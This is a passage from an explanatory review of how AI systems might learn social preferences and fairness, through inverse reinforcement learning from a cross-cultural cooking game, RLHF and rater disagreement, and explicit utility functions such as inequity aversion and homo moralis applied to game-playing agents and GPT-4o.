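Oliveira and colleagues next moved the cooks, onion stores and counters to make six new layouts, and tested the reward functions in them without further training. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three layouts, more in two and about the same number in one. The AI that learned from Latino participants had the higher sharing ratio in all six. These results are weaker evidence than six independent ones would be, because each layout compares the same two reward functions.

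The researchers argue that such transfer separates IRL from mimicry. Supervised learning could also reproduce each group's average behaviour in the original kitchen, but if the bridge moved, a copied series of steps would lead to the wrong place, while a reward for having an onion on the bridge would still apply. This seems right for literal copying, but the experiment didn't include an imitator that received the same 18 inputs. Such an imitator would also have the bridge's location, and it might cope with a new layout nearly as well.

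### From onions to money

The most ambitious test applied the learned generosity to a different problem. An AI and another player each have some money, and at every step the AI either keeps its money or donates one unit. The AI starts with 5 units and the other player with 2. At each step, each player loses either 1 unit, with probability 0.8, or 2 units, with probability 0.2. Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the AI receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units, while the other player receives 2.

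By these figures, the AI earns about 1.25 units per step on average and spends 1.2, so it barely breaks even. The other player earns about 0.25 and has the same expenses, so without donations he soon runs out. The AI can't support him indefinitely without running out too.

Oliveira and colleagues carried over two of the 18 inputs. They turned "onions in pot" into "I have the resource" and "other agent has onion" into "other agent has the resource". The AI's reward at each step is:

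reward = (1 if the AI has money) + w × (1 if the other player has money) − (1 if the AI's balance falls to zero)

The weight w is 0 for a completely selfish AI and 1 for a fully altruistic one. It is 0.08 for the AI that learned from White participants and 0.27 for the AI that learned from Latino participants.

Suppose one donated unit keeps the other player above zero for one more step, which is worth w to the AI. If the AI later needs that unit itself, it goes broke for a step and loses 2 points, one from the missing reward and one from the penalty. Donating is worthwhile when the chance of needing the unit is below w/2. This threshold is 4% for a weight of 0.08, 13.5% for a weight of 0.27 and 50% for the fully altruistic AI.

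The results fit this calculation. Over 100 episodes of 100 steps each, the AI with the weight of 0.27 donated more often than the AI with 0.08. This was still true when the researchers doubled the episode length or changed the odds of large expenses. The AIs tended to donate when their own balance was high and the other player's had run out.

But if one AI has a weight of 0.27, the other has 0.08 and they are otherwise identical, the first will almost certainly donate more. The hard part of the transfer was recognising that an onion in one game plays the same role as money in another, and the researchers did this by hand. They acknowledge this and add that hand-made features can introduce bias. Rajesh Rao, the senior researcher, told the University of Washington that he expects the approach to scale with a larger and more varied set of data from each culture. More games about onions would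 improve the estimates of the weights without teaching an AI that onions resemble money.

The reward also has no term for the gap between the players. Suppose the AI has 50 units and the other player has 1. Since both have money, the AI's only reason to donate is to stop the other player running out later. A person who feels guilty about being ahead would have reason to give at once and keep giving until the gap closed. The AI couldn't have learned this guilt from the cooking game, because its inputs didn't include either player's score. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the reward function may capture fairness implicitly, since the left cook has an unfair advantage. It may, but the cook who could receive help was always the one at a disadvantage, so we can't tell a wish to help from a dislike of unfairness in these data.

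Nobody has compared the AIs' donations with people's, because no human played the donation game. The comparison is more important because the two weights differ by a factor of 3.4, while the groups' rates of sharing onions differed by a factor of 1.7. This isn't necessarily a contradiction, since behaviour need not change in proportion to a weight. Oliveira and colleagues propose running the comparison, and say a mismatch would mean the AI is culturally misaligned. As a reason to expect a mismatch, they cite a study by Cronk in which Maasai men played the trust game differently when the researcher framed it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

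### What the learned weights measure

The figures 0.08 and 0.27 may also not accurately measure how altruistic the two groups are. The researchers paid participants $2 for about ten minutes, however many soups they delivered. Sharing an onion therefore meant fewer points but no less money, and someone who didn't care about points gave up nothing by sharing. The groups may have differed partly in how much they wanted to win. Oliveira and colleagues say that not paying for points may have exaggerated the difference between the groups.

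Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, offer a partial solution. They model agents that weigh their own welfare against other people's. They find that an observer can reliably separate altruism from what an agent enjoys for its own sake by placing the agent in different groups. For example, a woman may carry onions to the bridge because she wants to help, or because she likes the walk. If she stops when her partner has plenty of onions, she probably wanted to help. Oliveira and colleagues couldn't make this comparison because all their training data came from one kind of partner in one kitchen. After separating the two motives, Villin and Dimitrakakis can also produce behaviour with any chosen level of altruism, including levels nobody demonstrated.

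The groups also differed in gender balance. Men made up 48% of the Latino participants and 22% of the White ones, and men shared more than women in the first round. Oliveira and colleagues report that the effect of gender was twice as large as the difference between the cultural groups. If that means men shared 0.2 more onions per soup than women, the imbalance would produce a gap of about 0.05 between the groups, half of the gap they found. The Latino participants still shared significantly more when the researchers controlled for gender, age and political orientation. But the AIs learned from the uncorrected traces, so some of what they learned as a cultural difference is probably a difference between men and women.

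A few generous people may also have had a large influence. The average across all participants was about 0.18 onions shared per soup. But participants put 476 onions on the bridge and 2,482 in pots, enough for at most 827 soups, which gives at least 0.58 onions shared per soup. The average could be lower because, for example, it leaves out people who gave away many onions and never finished a soup. These people would still affect the AI's training, which counted each onion rather than each participant.

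Oliveira and colleagues list further limits. They didn't ask participants what they believed about the other cook. They studied two groups and one behaviour, in a game with a single obvious way to be generous, whereas real situations often have no clear right answer. It is also unknown how much data an AI would need to learn a new group's values while working with its members.

### Copying a person's reward or serving it

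Even if the weights were perfect, an AI that copied them might not be much use to anyone. If a woman's utility is her own payoff plus 0.27 times everyone else's, an AI that adopted the same formula would give full weight to its own payoff and a weight of only 0.27 to everyone else's, including hers.

Suppose Ana has this utility, and an AI must choose between taking £10 for itself, giving Ana £10 and giving a stranger £30. The table shows the value of each option for an AI that copies Ana's reward and for one that serves it, assuming Ana cares as much about the AI's payoff as about a stranger's.

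| Option | AI copies Ana's reward | AI serves Ana's reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI gets £10 | 10 | 2.7 |
| Ana gets £10 | 2.7 | 10 |
| Stranger gets £30 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

The AI keeps the money if it copies Ana and gives it to her if it serves her. In Oliveira and colleagues' donation experiment, the AIs copied people. The AI that learned from Latino participants put nearly four times as much weight on its own solvency as on the other player's. For the AI that learned from White participants, the ratio was more than twelve to one.

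Removing the term for the AI's own payoff and keeping the rest would also discard what the AI learned about how generous people are. A weight of 0.27 measures how much of her own payoff a person would give up for someone else's. Without a payoff of its own to weigh against other people's, an AI with a weight of 0.08 would behave exactly like one with a weight of 0.27, and both would give everything away.

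In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) use the example of coffee to argue that a robot should serve people's desires rather than copy them. A robot can learn from people's behaviour in the morning that they want coffee, but it should help them get coffee rather than want coffee for itself. In the game they define, a human and a robot act together, and both receive the reward given by the human's reward function. Only the human knows this function, so the robot uses Bayesian inference to learn it as it watches her.

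In their worked example, the human can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot watches her and can then make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. At first the robot considers every θ equally likely. If she makes two staples, and would do so only when θ is below one third, the robot's best estimate of θ becomes one sixth. By that estimate, 90 staples are worth 75 to her and 50 of each are worth 50, so the robot makes staples.

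Standard IRL assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them, but a person can do better by giving a slightly misleading demonstration. Suppose the human's θ is 0.49. Left to herself, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that made the standard assumption would infer that θ was below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02, but the robot infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

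Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this idea in simulations of a robot learning to navigate a grid, with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. The robot estimated the reward function better from demonstrations designed to teach than from demonstrations that earned the most reward. They conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach the robot rather than just perform the task.

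People may do the same with generosity. A mother who wants her son to share may give away more of her lunch when he is watching. An AI that didn't account for this would overestimate her altruism, but if it modelled her as teaching, it could learn how she wants others to behave. The participants in the cooking game had no reason to teach, since they didn't know an AI would learn from them.

Cooperative IRL makes clear whose payoff counts, but it doesn't make an AI fair to third parties. In the example above, Ana's AI gives her £10 rather than giving the stranger £30, because that is what she would choose. If she were spiteful towards strangers, the AI would help her harm them. The game also has only one human, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention groups of people with competing aims as an interesting extension. They also concede that their optimal solution assumes the human and the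 robot can follow a strategy fixed in advance, which is clearly infeasible in practice.

Learning from a whole group raises a similar problem. Suppose the cooks in a community share 30% of their onions with members of their own ethnic group and 5% with everyone else. If the inputs include the partner's ethnicity, IRL will adjust the reward until the AI discriminates in the same way. The gradient is then zero, and nothing in the algorithm marks this as a mistake. Oliveira and colleagues point out that children acquire racial biases by watching adults, and suggest filtering both what the AI learns from and what it does.

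Such filters would probably help, but somebody has to decide what they block. Oliveira and colleagues propose IRL partly as an alternative to a universal code of values, and a rule against discrimination that applies in every community is a small part of such a code. This compromise seems reasonable, but it means that observation alone can't supply all of an AI's values. Oliveira and colleagues also warn that people could use an AI that mimics someone's culture to win and then exploit that person's trust.

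### Recovering what people value, and how much

Designers can more easily check which values an AI has learned if those values have names. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that first learns what each value means in a particular setting, such as which routes count as comfortable. It then learns how much weight a particular agent puts on each value.

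The first step uses comparisons because observing good behaviour reveals too little. If people always choose A over B and C, an observer learns nothing about whether B is better than C. The method therefore takes pairs of trajectories, and each pair is labelled with a number between 0 and 1 for how much better one trajectory serves the value than the other. The softmax rule gives this number at a temperature of 1, using each trajectory's score for the value instead of its utility.

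A neural network learns rewards that reproduce these numbers. If it reproduces them perfectly, and chains of comparisons connect all the trajectories, its scores for those trajectories equal the true scores plus a constant. In the second step, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues define an agent's reward as a weighted sum of the value rewards and use the maximum-entropy loop to find the weights.

They tested the method on simulated agents in two settings. In one, a firefighter in a burning high-rise balances "professionalism" (good safety practice) against "proximity" (saving as many lives as possible, even at great risk). The method recovered the weight the agents gave each value to within about 0.002. The resulting reward functions also predicted more than 99% of the agents' preferences between random pairs of trajectories.

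The other setting was a 714-segment map of Shanghai's roads, where agents chose routes according to sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learned policies matched the agents' routes perfectly, but some of the learned weights were wrong. For an agent with weights of 0 on sustainability, 0.33 on comfort and 0.67 on efficiency, the method returned 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Fast roads in this network also save fuel, so an agent who cares only about speed behaves much like one who also cares about fuel.

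The error would matter whenever a route saved fuel but took longer. Suppose one route is as comfortable as another but takes 1 more unit of time and uses 4 fewer units of fuel. It is worse by 0.67 under the agent's true weights but better by about 0.15 under the learned weights, so an AI acting for her would choose a route that she would refuse. The same problem could arise with altruism when helping also benefits the helper, as it does for the man who expects his neighbour to help with his roof.

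These results also come from favourable conditions, because in the second step Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues gave the algorithm the simulated agents' exact policies instead of a limited set of observed trips. The method allows no negative weights, so it can't represent spite. It also assumes that everyone in a society understands each value in roughly the same way, which the researchers say may not hold in multicultural societies. Fairness is one of their examples of a value with several meanings, since it can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of work. Two people who weight fairness equally could therefore disagree about whether the left cook owes the right cook any onions.

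## Learning from human ratings and comparisons

Developers can also ask people what they think is fair, instead of inferring it from their behaviour. In preference learning, raters compare two outputs from an AI and pick the better one, and developers then train the AI to produce outputs that raters would pick. The most common version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which helped turn base models into assistants such as ChatGPT. Raters judge what an AI ought to say or do and give up nothing themselves, whereas players who share money in a dictator game keep less for themselves.

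### From comparisons to a trained model

Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe three stages of training. Developers first train a base model on good example answers. They then collect raters' choices between pairs of answers and train a reward model, usually another language model that outputs a single number, to predict those choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the model from the first stage to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

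The reward model relies on the Bradley-Terry formula. For answers A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B):

P(raters prefer A) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

This is the softmax rule with a temperature of 1 and rewards in place of utilities. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

Suppose two people earn £100 together, with one doing 70% of the work, and ask an AI how to divide the money. Answer A recommends £50 each, and answer B recommends £70 and £30. If two thirds of raters prefer A, the formula gives e^(r(A) − r(B)) = 2, so the reward gap is ln 2, or about 0.69.

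A language model that simply maximised this reward would always recommend the equal split, however small the gap. It might also find strange answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Developers therefore penalise it for moving away from the starting model:

objective = average reward − λ × KL(trained model, starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ, and λ is the penalty coefficient. The best policy under this objective has a simple form, where y is any answer:

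P_trained(y) ∝ P_start(y) × e^(r(y)/λ)

In the example, training multiplies the odds of the equal split by 2^(1/λ). The table shows how often the trained model would recommend the equal split if it chose only between these two answers.

| Penalty coefficient λ | Starting model equally likely to give either answer | Starting model nine times as likely to recommend £70 and £30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
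| 1 | 67% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 99.1% |

With equal starting odds and a coefficient of 1, the model reproduces the raters' two-to-one preference. With a coefficient of 0.1, the odds become 2^10, or about 1,000 to 1, and the answer that a third of raters preferred almost disappears. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this "preference collapse" and point out that it can happen even if the reward model has learned people's preferences perfectly. Stopping training early reduces the distortion, but the training objective is still wrong.

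The last column also matters in practice. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, a small open language model, the starting model often gave one answer a much higher probability than the other. They suspect that length is part of the reason, because each extra word lowers an answer's probability. A model could therefore come to favour one idea of fairness because that idea takes fewer words to state.

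Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it doesn't solve the problem. As Raheja and Pochhi explain, it treats λ × ln(P_trained/P_start) as the reward, up to a constant, so fitting a two-to-one preference still requires multiplying the starting model's odds of giving the preferred response over the other by 2^(1/λ).

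Always giving the majority's answer can be reasonable. The two workers need a single recommendation, and most raters would give them the equal split. But the reward gap measures how many raters prefer an answer, not how much they care. If the majority had a mild preference and the minority thought the equal split was a serious injustice, the gap would still be ln 2. If millions of people ask the same model about fairness, almost none will hear that a third of raters disagree.

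### Why raters disagree

The fitted reward also hides the reasons for disagreement. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that developers can't recover these reasons from anonymous raters who must pick one of two answers. Each of the following populations picks the equal split two thirds of the time:

- **Waverers:** every rater picks the equal split with a probability of two thirds.
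- **Fixed camps:** two thirds of raters always pick the equal split, and one third never do.
- **Mostly indifferent:** one third of raters firmly prefer the equal split, and the rest think both answers are fine and toss a coin.

| | Waverers | Fixed camps | Mostly indifferent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two different raters disagree | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| One rater contradicts herself when asked twice | 44% | 0% | 33% |
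| Raters decline to choose, if they may | 0% | 0% | 67% |

The right response depends on the population. Developers could average out the answers of raters who waver, but raters in fixed camps really disagree, and indifferent raters would accept either answer. Saravanan and colleagues show that developers can measure lasting disagreement by asking the same rater twice, and indifference by letting raters decline. In their simulations, a program that had to pick the right response did so reliably only with both kinds of data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reports a related result, that standard estimation methods can't use anonymous comparisons to measure how much preferences vary between raters, but that pairs of comparisons by the same person are enough.

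The effort both changes require seems small compared with the harm of misreading a third of the population. But Saravanan and colleagues used only synthetic data, and their method assumes that a rater's second answer doesn't depend on her first. Real raters may remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, which would make people who waver look like groups with fixed opinions.

### Training with diverse raters

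Xiao and colleagues replace the usual penalty in the training objective with a bonus for varied answers, equal to −ln P(y). The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r(y), where r(y) is its reward. A two-to-one preference in the reward model therefore becomes two-to-one odds in the trained model, whatever the starting model's odds were. When applied to all possible text, the method made the small model OPT-1.3B write near-gibberish, so they restricted the bonus to answers that were already reasonably likely under the starting model. The restricted version reduced the divergence between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. A perfect match would score 0, so much of the mismatch remained.

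Matching the raters' proportions would also treat workers arbitrarily, even though it would represent the raters' views accurately. The system would tell one pair of workers in three to split the money £70 and £30, and tell the other two, in identical circumstances, to take £50 each.

Another approach is to learn more than one reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes methods that sort raters into groups and fit a reward model to each group, and others that give each user their own reward. Few users provide enough comparisons to train a separate model, so methods of the second kind usually assume that each user's reward is a weighted combination of a few shared components. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) fits the components and each rater's weights at the same time.

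Suppose an equality component scores the equal split 2 points above the £70 split, and a contribution component scores it 2 points below. A rater who puts a weight of 0.8 on equality and 0.2 on contribution has a reward gap of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, and picks the equal split 77% of the time. A rater with the opposite weights picks it 23% of the time. The same weights could predict each rater's views on rent or inheritance. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) learns shared components from anonymised feedback. Given the results on anonymous comparisons, such a method needs either several labels from the same person or assumptions about how answers to different questions relate.

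Personal reward models suit questions like which drink to recommend, but fairness usually involves at least two people. If the worker who did 70% of the work asks her AI and her colleague asks his, each may hear the answer they already favoured, and they will still have to agree on how to divide the £100. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* treats the personal reward models as potential jurors, with later stages for democratic filtering and for adapting the jury. A jury seems more promising for fairness because it can give both workers the same answer, but the method is only a proof of concept so far.

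A system could also represent the reward as a range rather than a single number. A wide range for the equal split would show that people disagree about it, and the AI could explain both views or ask the workers what they had agreed beforehand. Comparisons alone don't determine the width of this range, so *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds coarse labels of answer quality as fixed reference points.

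All these methods depend on who does the rating. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work by Ali and colleagues, who found that the raters' demographic mix and the handling of their disagreements can change how a trained model behaves. Developers increasingly save money by having an AI simulate raters, but the simulation is less accurate for some people than for others. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose spending the budget for human labels where it adds most to a measure of social welfare. The gain from a label depends on how much it would improve the data about a person, how good those data already are, and what priority the designers give that person. Ding, Gao and colleagues prove that their selection is optimal for the estimated welfare measure. But the designers still have to choose the measure, which requires a view about fairness before they can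 collect other people's views.

### What feedback training does to predictions of people

Even unanimous raters might give an AI a misleading picture of human behaviour, because people don't always do what they approve of. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested this with 120 pairs of open-weight language models. Each pair consisted of a base model and a post-trained model from the same developer. The task was to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of repeated game:

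- In bargaining, two players took turns proposing how to divide money that lost value each round.
- In persuasion, a seller who might know a product's quality sent messages to a buyer over 20 rounds.
- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller exchanged price offers.
- In the matrix games, people played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or of a coordination game in which the players prefer different outcomes.

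The researchers showed each model the rules and history of a game up to a person's decision, then recorded the probability the model gave to each possible choice. They paired base models with post-trained models, and the model whose probabilities correlated more strongly with people's actual choices won the comparison. After they excluded pairs in which either model rarely gave a valid answer or both predicted poorly, 235 comparisons remained. Base models won 213 and post-trained models won 22, a ratio of 9.7 to 1. Formatting explains only part of this gap, since base models still won by about 5 to 1 when both models received the same format.

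In games that people play only once, the result reversed. Shapira and colleagues used 2,416 such games with about 93,000 human decisions, and post-trained models won 57 comparisons to 14, or 4.1 to 1. The same reversal appeared inside the repeated games:

| Game | Round one: base wins to post-trained wins | Later rounds: base wins to post-trained wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bargaining | 32 to 61 | 82 to 4 |
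| Negotiation | 33 to 39 | 56 to 1 |
| Persuasion | 23 to 30 | 31 to 8 |

Shapira and colleagues attribute this to raters' approval of answers that are cooperative, fair and socially appropriate. Feedback training therefore teaches a model what people endorse, which is a decent guide to their first move. But after a few rounds, people start to return favours and punish bad treatment, and the training has led the model to underestimate how likely these reactions are.

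The formula for the trained policy shows how this could happen. Suppose a base model predicts that a man whose partner has just defected will defect in return 60% of the time (odds of 3 to 2). If raters prefer the forgiving response by three to one and λ is 0.5, training divides those odds by 3^2 = 9. The trained model predicts that he will retaliate only 14% of the time.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it separately from other causes. Post-training usually includes both instruction tuning and human feedback, and Shapira and colleagues compared models only before and after the whole process. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) also found that post-training makes models match human behaviour less closely, across model families, sizes and training objectives, and that the decline is greater in newer models. If the decline occurs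 whatever the training objective, raters' approval may not be its main cause.

In the one-shot games, Shapira and colleagues measured how "normative" a model was by its closeness to Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own move. Post-trained models were closer to equilibrium than base models, with a mean correlation of 0.41 compared with 0.28. But the equilibrium of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is for both players to defect, which hardly anyone would call fair or cooperative. Post-trained models may score higher on this measure because they recall textbook answers rather than because they have learned what raters endorse.

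Another possibility is that post-training makes models worse at using a long history of moves. Shapira and colleagues reject the idea that post-training damages models in general, because post-trained models win in some settings. But they leave open which aspects of repeated play matter, and their results would also fit if post-training harmed only the ability to track history.

The size of the base models' advantage, which the win counts don't show, varied by game. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the median base model's correlation with human choices was higher by 0.43 in negotiation and 0.36 in bargaining, but by only 0.11 in the matrix games, which include the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where reciprocity is easiest to see. The people in all four kinds of game played against language models, although most didn't know it.

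Finally, the study measured prediction, not how the models themselves play, so a model that underestimates retaliation isn't necessarily generous.

### What people approve of when an AI plays for them

Raters may also hold AIs and people to different standards. Niszczota and Antoniou tested this with 2,658 people from the UK and the US, using Krupka and Weber's procedure for measuring norms. In their first experiment, 1,153 British participants rated the ways a dictator could split £10. Half read that the dictator was a person, and half read that a person had delegated the decision to a language model.

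Participants rated the equal split most appropriate whether a person or a language model made the decision. But they rated the language model's decision lower than a person's for every gift from £0 to £7, which is eight of the eleven possible splits. On a scale from −1 to 1, the largest difference was 0.21, for a gift of £4. The difference was larger for selfish splits than for generous ones, so people seem to tolerate stinginess less from a machine. An equal split isn't stingy, but its rating was also 0.20 lower for the language model, so people probably object partly to delegating the decision at all.

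In the second experiment, 1,505 American participants rated how appropriate it is to refuse each offer in an ultimatum game. They found it about as appropriate for a language model to refuse an offer on someone's behalf as for a person to refuse it. They found it no more appropriate to refuse a low offer from a language model than the same offer from a person, but they found it more appropriate to refuse a generous offer (£6 or more) when it came from a model. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that such offers seem unfair to the person whose money the model is giving away.

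People want an AI delegate to be fair to both the stranger and the person it works for. An equal split is fair to both, so the delegate shouldn't be as generous as possible. People also let it enforce fairness. Refusing a £1 offer is a kind of retaliation, and people don't seem to mind it more from a machine than from a person. This complicates the claim by Shapira and colleagues that raters wouldn't endorse retaliation.

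These ratings are judgements about norms, and people's behaviour can differ. Niszczota and Antoniou cite a 2025 experiment by Borthakur and colleagues in which people refused low offers more often when they came from an AI than from a person, but refused high offers less often. This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from the ratings. Borthakur and colleagues used a repeated game, which may explain some of the difference.

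### Should an AI copy approval or behaviour?

In the dictator game, an AI that learned from approval would give £5 out of £10, while one that learned from behaviour would give the human average of £2.80 or, if it copied people one at a time, often nothing.

One reason to learn from behaviour rather than ratings is that raters can endorse generosity without giving anything up, and they may be trying to look good or to guess what the developers want. A person who gives £3 to a stranger has shown that she cares about the stranger at least a little. Behaviour also shows how people react in practice, which can differ from how they think people should react. Suppose a woman asks an AI whether she should offer her business partner 20% of the profits. She needs to know that he may refuse out of anger, even if refusing would be petty and would cost him money. An AI that had learned only how people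 ought to behave might tell her that he will accept.

The case for learning from approval rather than behaviour is that people often act worse than they would like to, out of spite, carelessness or temptation. Someone who keeps the whole £10 may still think that she should have shared it, and few people would want an AI to repeat that lapse on their behalf. Approval can also depend on who is acting, so raters can say what a machine should do with someone else's money, which can't be learned from records of how people spend their own.

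An AI should probably use what people approve of to decide how to act, and use how people behave to predict what they will do. A good delegate needs to do both, since it should make an offer that people would consider fair and foresee how the other person will react. The results from Shapira and colleagues suggest that current training improves the first ability but weakens the second somewhat, though developers could in principle keep a base model to make the predictions.

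Raters' approval can teach an AI about giving things up for others only if the raters see examples of it, and some datasets labelled "prosocial" contain none. *ProSocialAlign* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset of about 23,500 prompts, many of them about harmful or distressing subjects, with two safe answers to each. The labels show which answer is better on empathy, sensitivity, non-judgement, truthfulness and helpfulness. These are good qualities in a reply to someone in distress, but none of them involves giving anything up. An AI could score well on all five while refusing to share any of £10 with a stranger.

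Banerjee and colleagues used automated scoring models, not people, to choose the better answer in each pair, and then used the same models to test their system. On their own benchmark, the system raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's average match with the desired mix of qualities to 0.829, compared with 0.693 when they described the mix in the prompt. This shows that the system learned to produce answers that the scoring models rate highly, but it is weaker evidence that people would find the answers kinder.

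To teach an AI how much to give, raters would have to choose between answers that give different amounts to different people, with the losses and gains varying from case to case. If the answers in every pair differ only in tone, the fitted rewards will be the same whether the raters are altruistic or selfish.

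## Training on explicit social utility functions

Designers can write a social preference down as a formula, choose its weights, and train an AI to act on it, instead of learning the preference from people's choices or ratings. The formula sets exactly how much one player's loss counts against another's gain. Researchers first tried this with agents that play simple video games and have since applied it to language models.

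### Guilt and envy in game-playing agents

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) added Fehr and Schmidt's envy and guilt terms to the rewards of reinforcement learning agents. The agents played in groups of five on a grid, where eating an apple earned 1 point. They could also fine each other. The agent imposing the fine lost 1 point, and its target lost 50.

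The agents played two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody clears waste from a river in another part of the map. Cleaning earns nothing, so each agent earns more by picking apples while others clean. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. Each agent gains in the short run by picking fast, but the group does better if everyone holds back. Ordinary selfish agents did badly in both games.

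Fehr and Schmidt's formula compares final payoffs, but in these games the agents earn points at different moments. An agent that ate an apple one step before its neighbour would feel guilty at one step and envious at the next. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running totals that fade over time:

e(now) = d × e(one step ago) + r(now)

Here r is the points an agent earns and d, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the total fades. If d is 0.9, an apple adds 1 to the total when the agent eats it, and that contribution shrinks to 0.9 after one step and 0.35 after ten. At each step, the agent's reward is its points, minus α times its average shortfall against the other agents' totals, minus β times its average lead over them.

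| | Cleanup | Harvest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guilt added | Large improvement, with two of the five agents regularly cleaning | Small improvement |
| Envy added | No improvement | Large improvement, even with only one envious agent |

Guilt encourages cooperation in Cleanup because an agent that has eaten more apples than the others can shrink its lead by cleaning, which makes apples for them. Envy encourages cooperation in Harvest because an envious agent fines others as they pick too much. But each successful fine destroyed 51 points, and Hughes and colleagues report that the group lost a huge amount to fines.

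When the researchers delayed the guilt or envy signal, its benefit disappeared, which suggests that the extra terms helped largely by giving early warning. A selfish agent has to discover that picking an apple now leads to an empty field much later, whereas an agent with guilt or envy gets a signal straight away. But guilt also changed the agents' behavior when there was no long-term gain to discover. In a version of the dictator game, selfish agents never pressed a button that sent their remaining apples to another player, but guilty agents did, although this could only lower their own score.

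Hughes and colleagues got their best results with an α of 5 and a β of 0.05, while experiments on people give averages of about 0.47 and 0.33. The β values aren't directly comparable, because an agent loses points for the same lead at every step until it fades. If d is 0.9, an agent that eats an apple while ahead of everyone loses a total of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points to guilt. Still, the researchers chose these weights for how well they worked in the games rather than to match people's.

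Guilty agents were also easy to exploit. Guilt produced cooperation only when nearly the whole group had it, because otherwise a selfish agent could eat apples while the guilty ones cleaned. Later researchers tried other motives, some basing rewards on moral philosophy, first for simple game-playing agents and then for language models, and others taking their utility function from economic theory.

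### Acting as if everyone did the same

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used a utility function called *homo moralis*, which Alger and Weibull proposed in 2013. It describes someone who partly asks what would happen if everyone acted as she does:

U(x) = (1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x)

Here π is her own payoff, x is her strategy and y is the strategy she expects from the other player. The first term is the payoff she expects, and the second is the payoff she would get if the other player copied her. Kappa (κ) is the weight on this second, "Kantian" term. When κ is 0, she is *homo economicus*, who cares only about her own payoff.

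In the standard prisoner's dilemma (T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), a player with a κ of 0.5 values her options like this:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She cooperates | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 3 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |
| She defects | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 |

She cooperates with a cooperator because cooperating is worth 3 to her and defecting is worth 2.5. If the temptation T rose above 5, defecting would be worth more than 3 and she would exploit him. She also cooperates with a defector, so she isn't reciprocating.

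In this game the Kantian cooperates whenever κ is above one third, just as an altruist does whenever w is above one third. With other payoffs, their behavior can differ. An altruist with a w of 0.5 defects against a cooperator once T is above 4.5, but at a T of 4.8 the Kantian would still cooperate.

The *Homo moralis* utility function does little to encourage fairness in dividing a fixed sum. Suppose two people are equally likely to be the one who splits £10. If both would give away £g, each gets £5 on average, whatever g is. The Kantian term is therefore the same for every gift, so only the self-interest term affects the choice, and a *Homo moralis* agent gives nothing unless κ is exactly 1. Lu and colleagues likewise say that a Kantian in the ultimatum game proposes an unequal split and accepts any offer. The function discourages people from wasting joint gains, but a designer who wanted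 an AI to share £10 equally should choose a different one.

### Teaching GPT-4o two utility functions

Lu and colleagues first tested an August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without any extra training. It played simplified trust and ultimatum games and a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. Each game had six sets of payoffs. The researchers compared its choices with those of 112 people who had played the same games in a study by van Leeuwen and Alger.

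| Choice | People | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperates when moving first | 30% | 97% |
| Cooperates after the other cooperates | 31% | 98% |
| Cooperates after the other defects | 6% | 2% |
| Invests in the trust game | 44% | 97% |
| Returns money in the trust game | 33% | 95% |
| Proposes an equal split | 51% | 96% |
| Accepts an unequal split | 91% | 92% |

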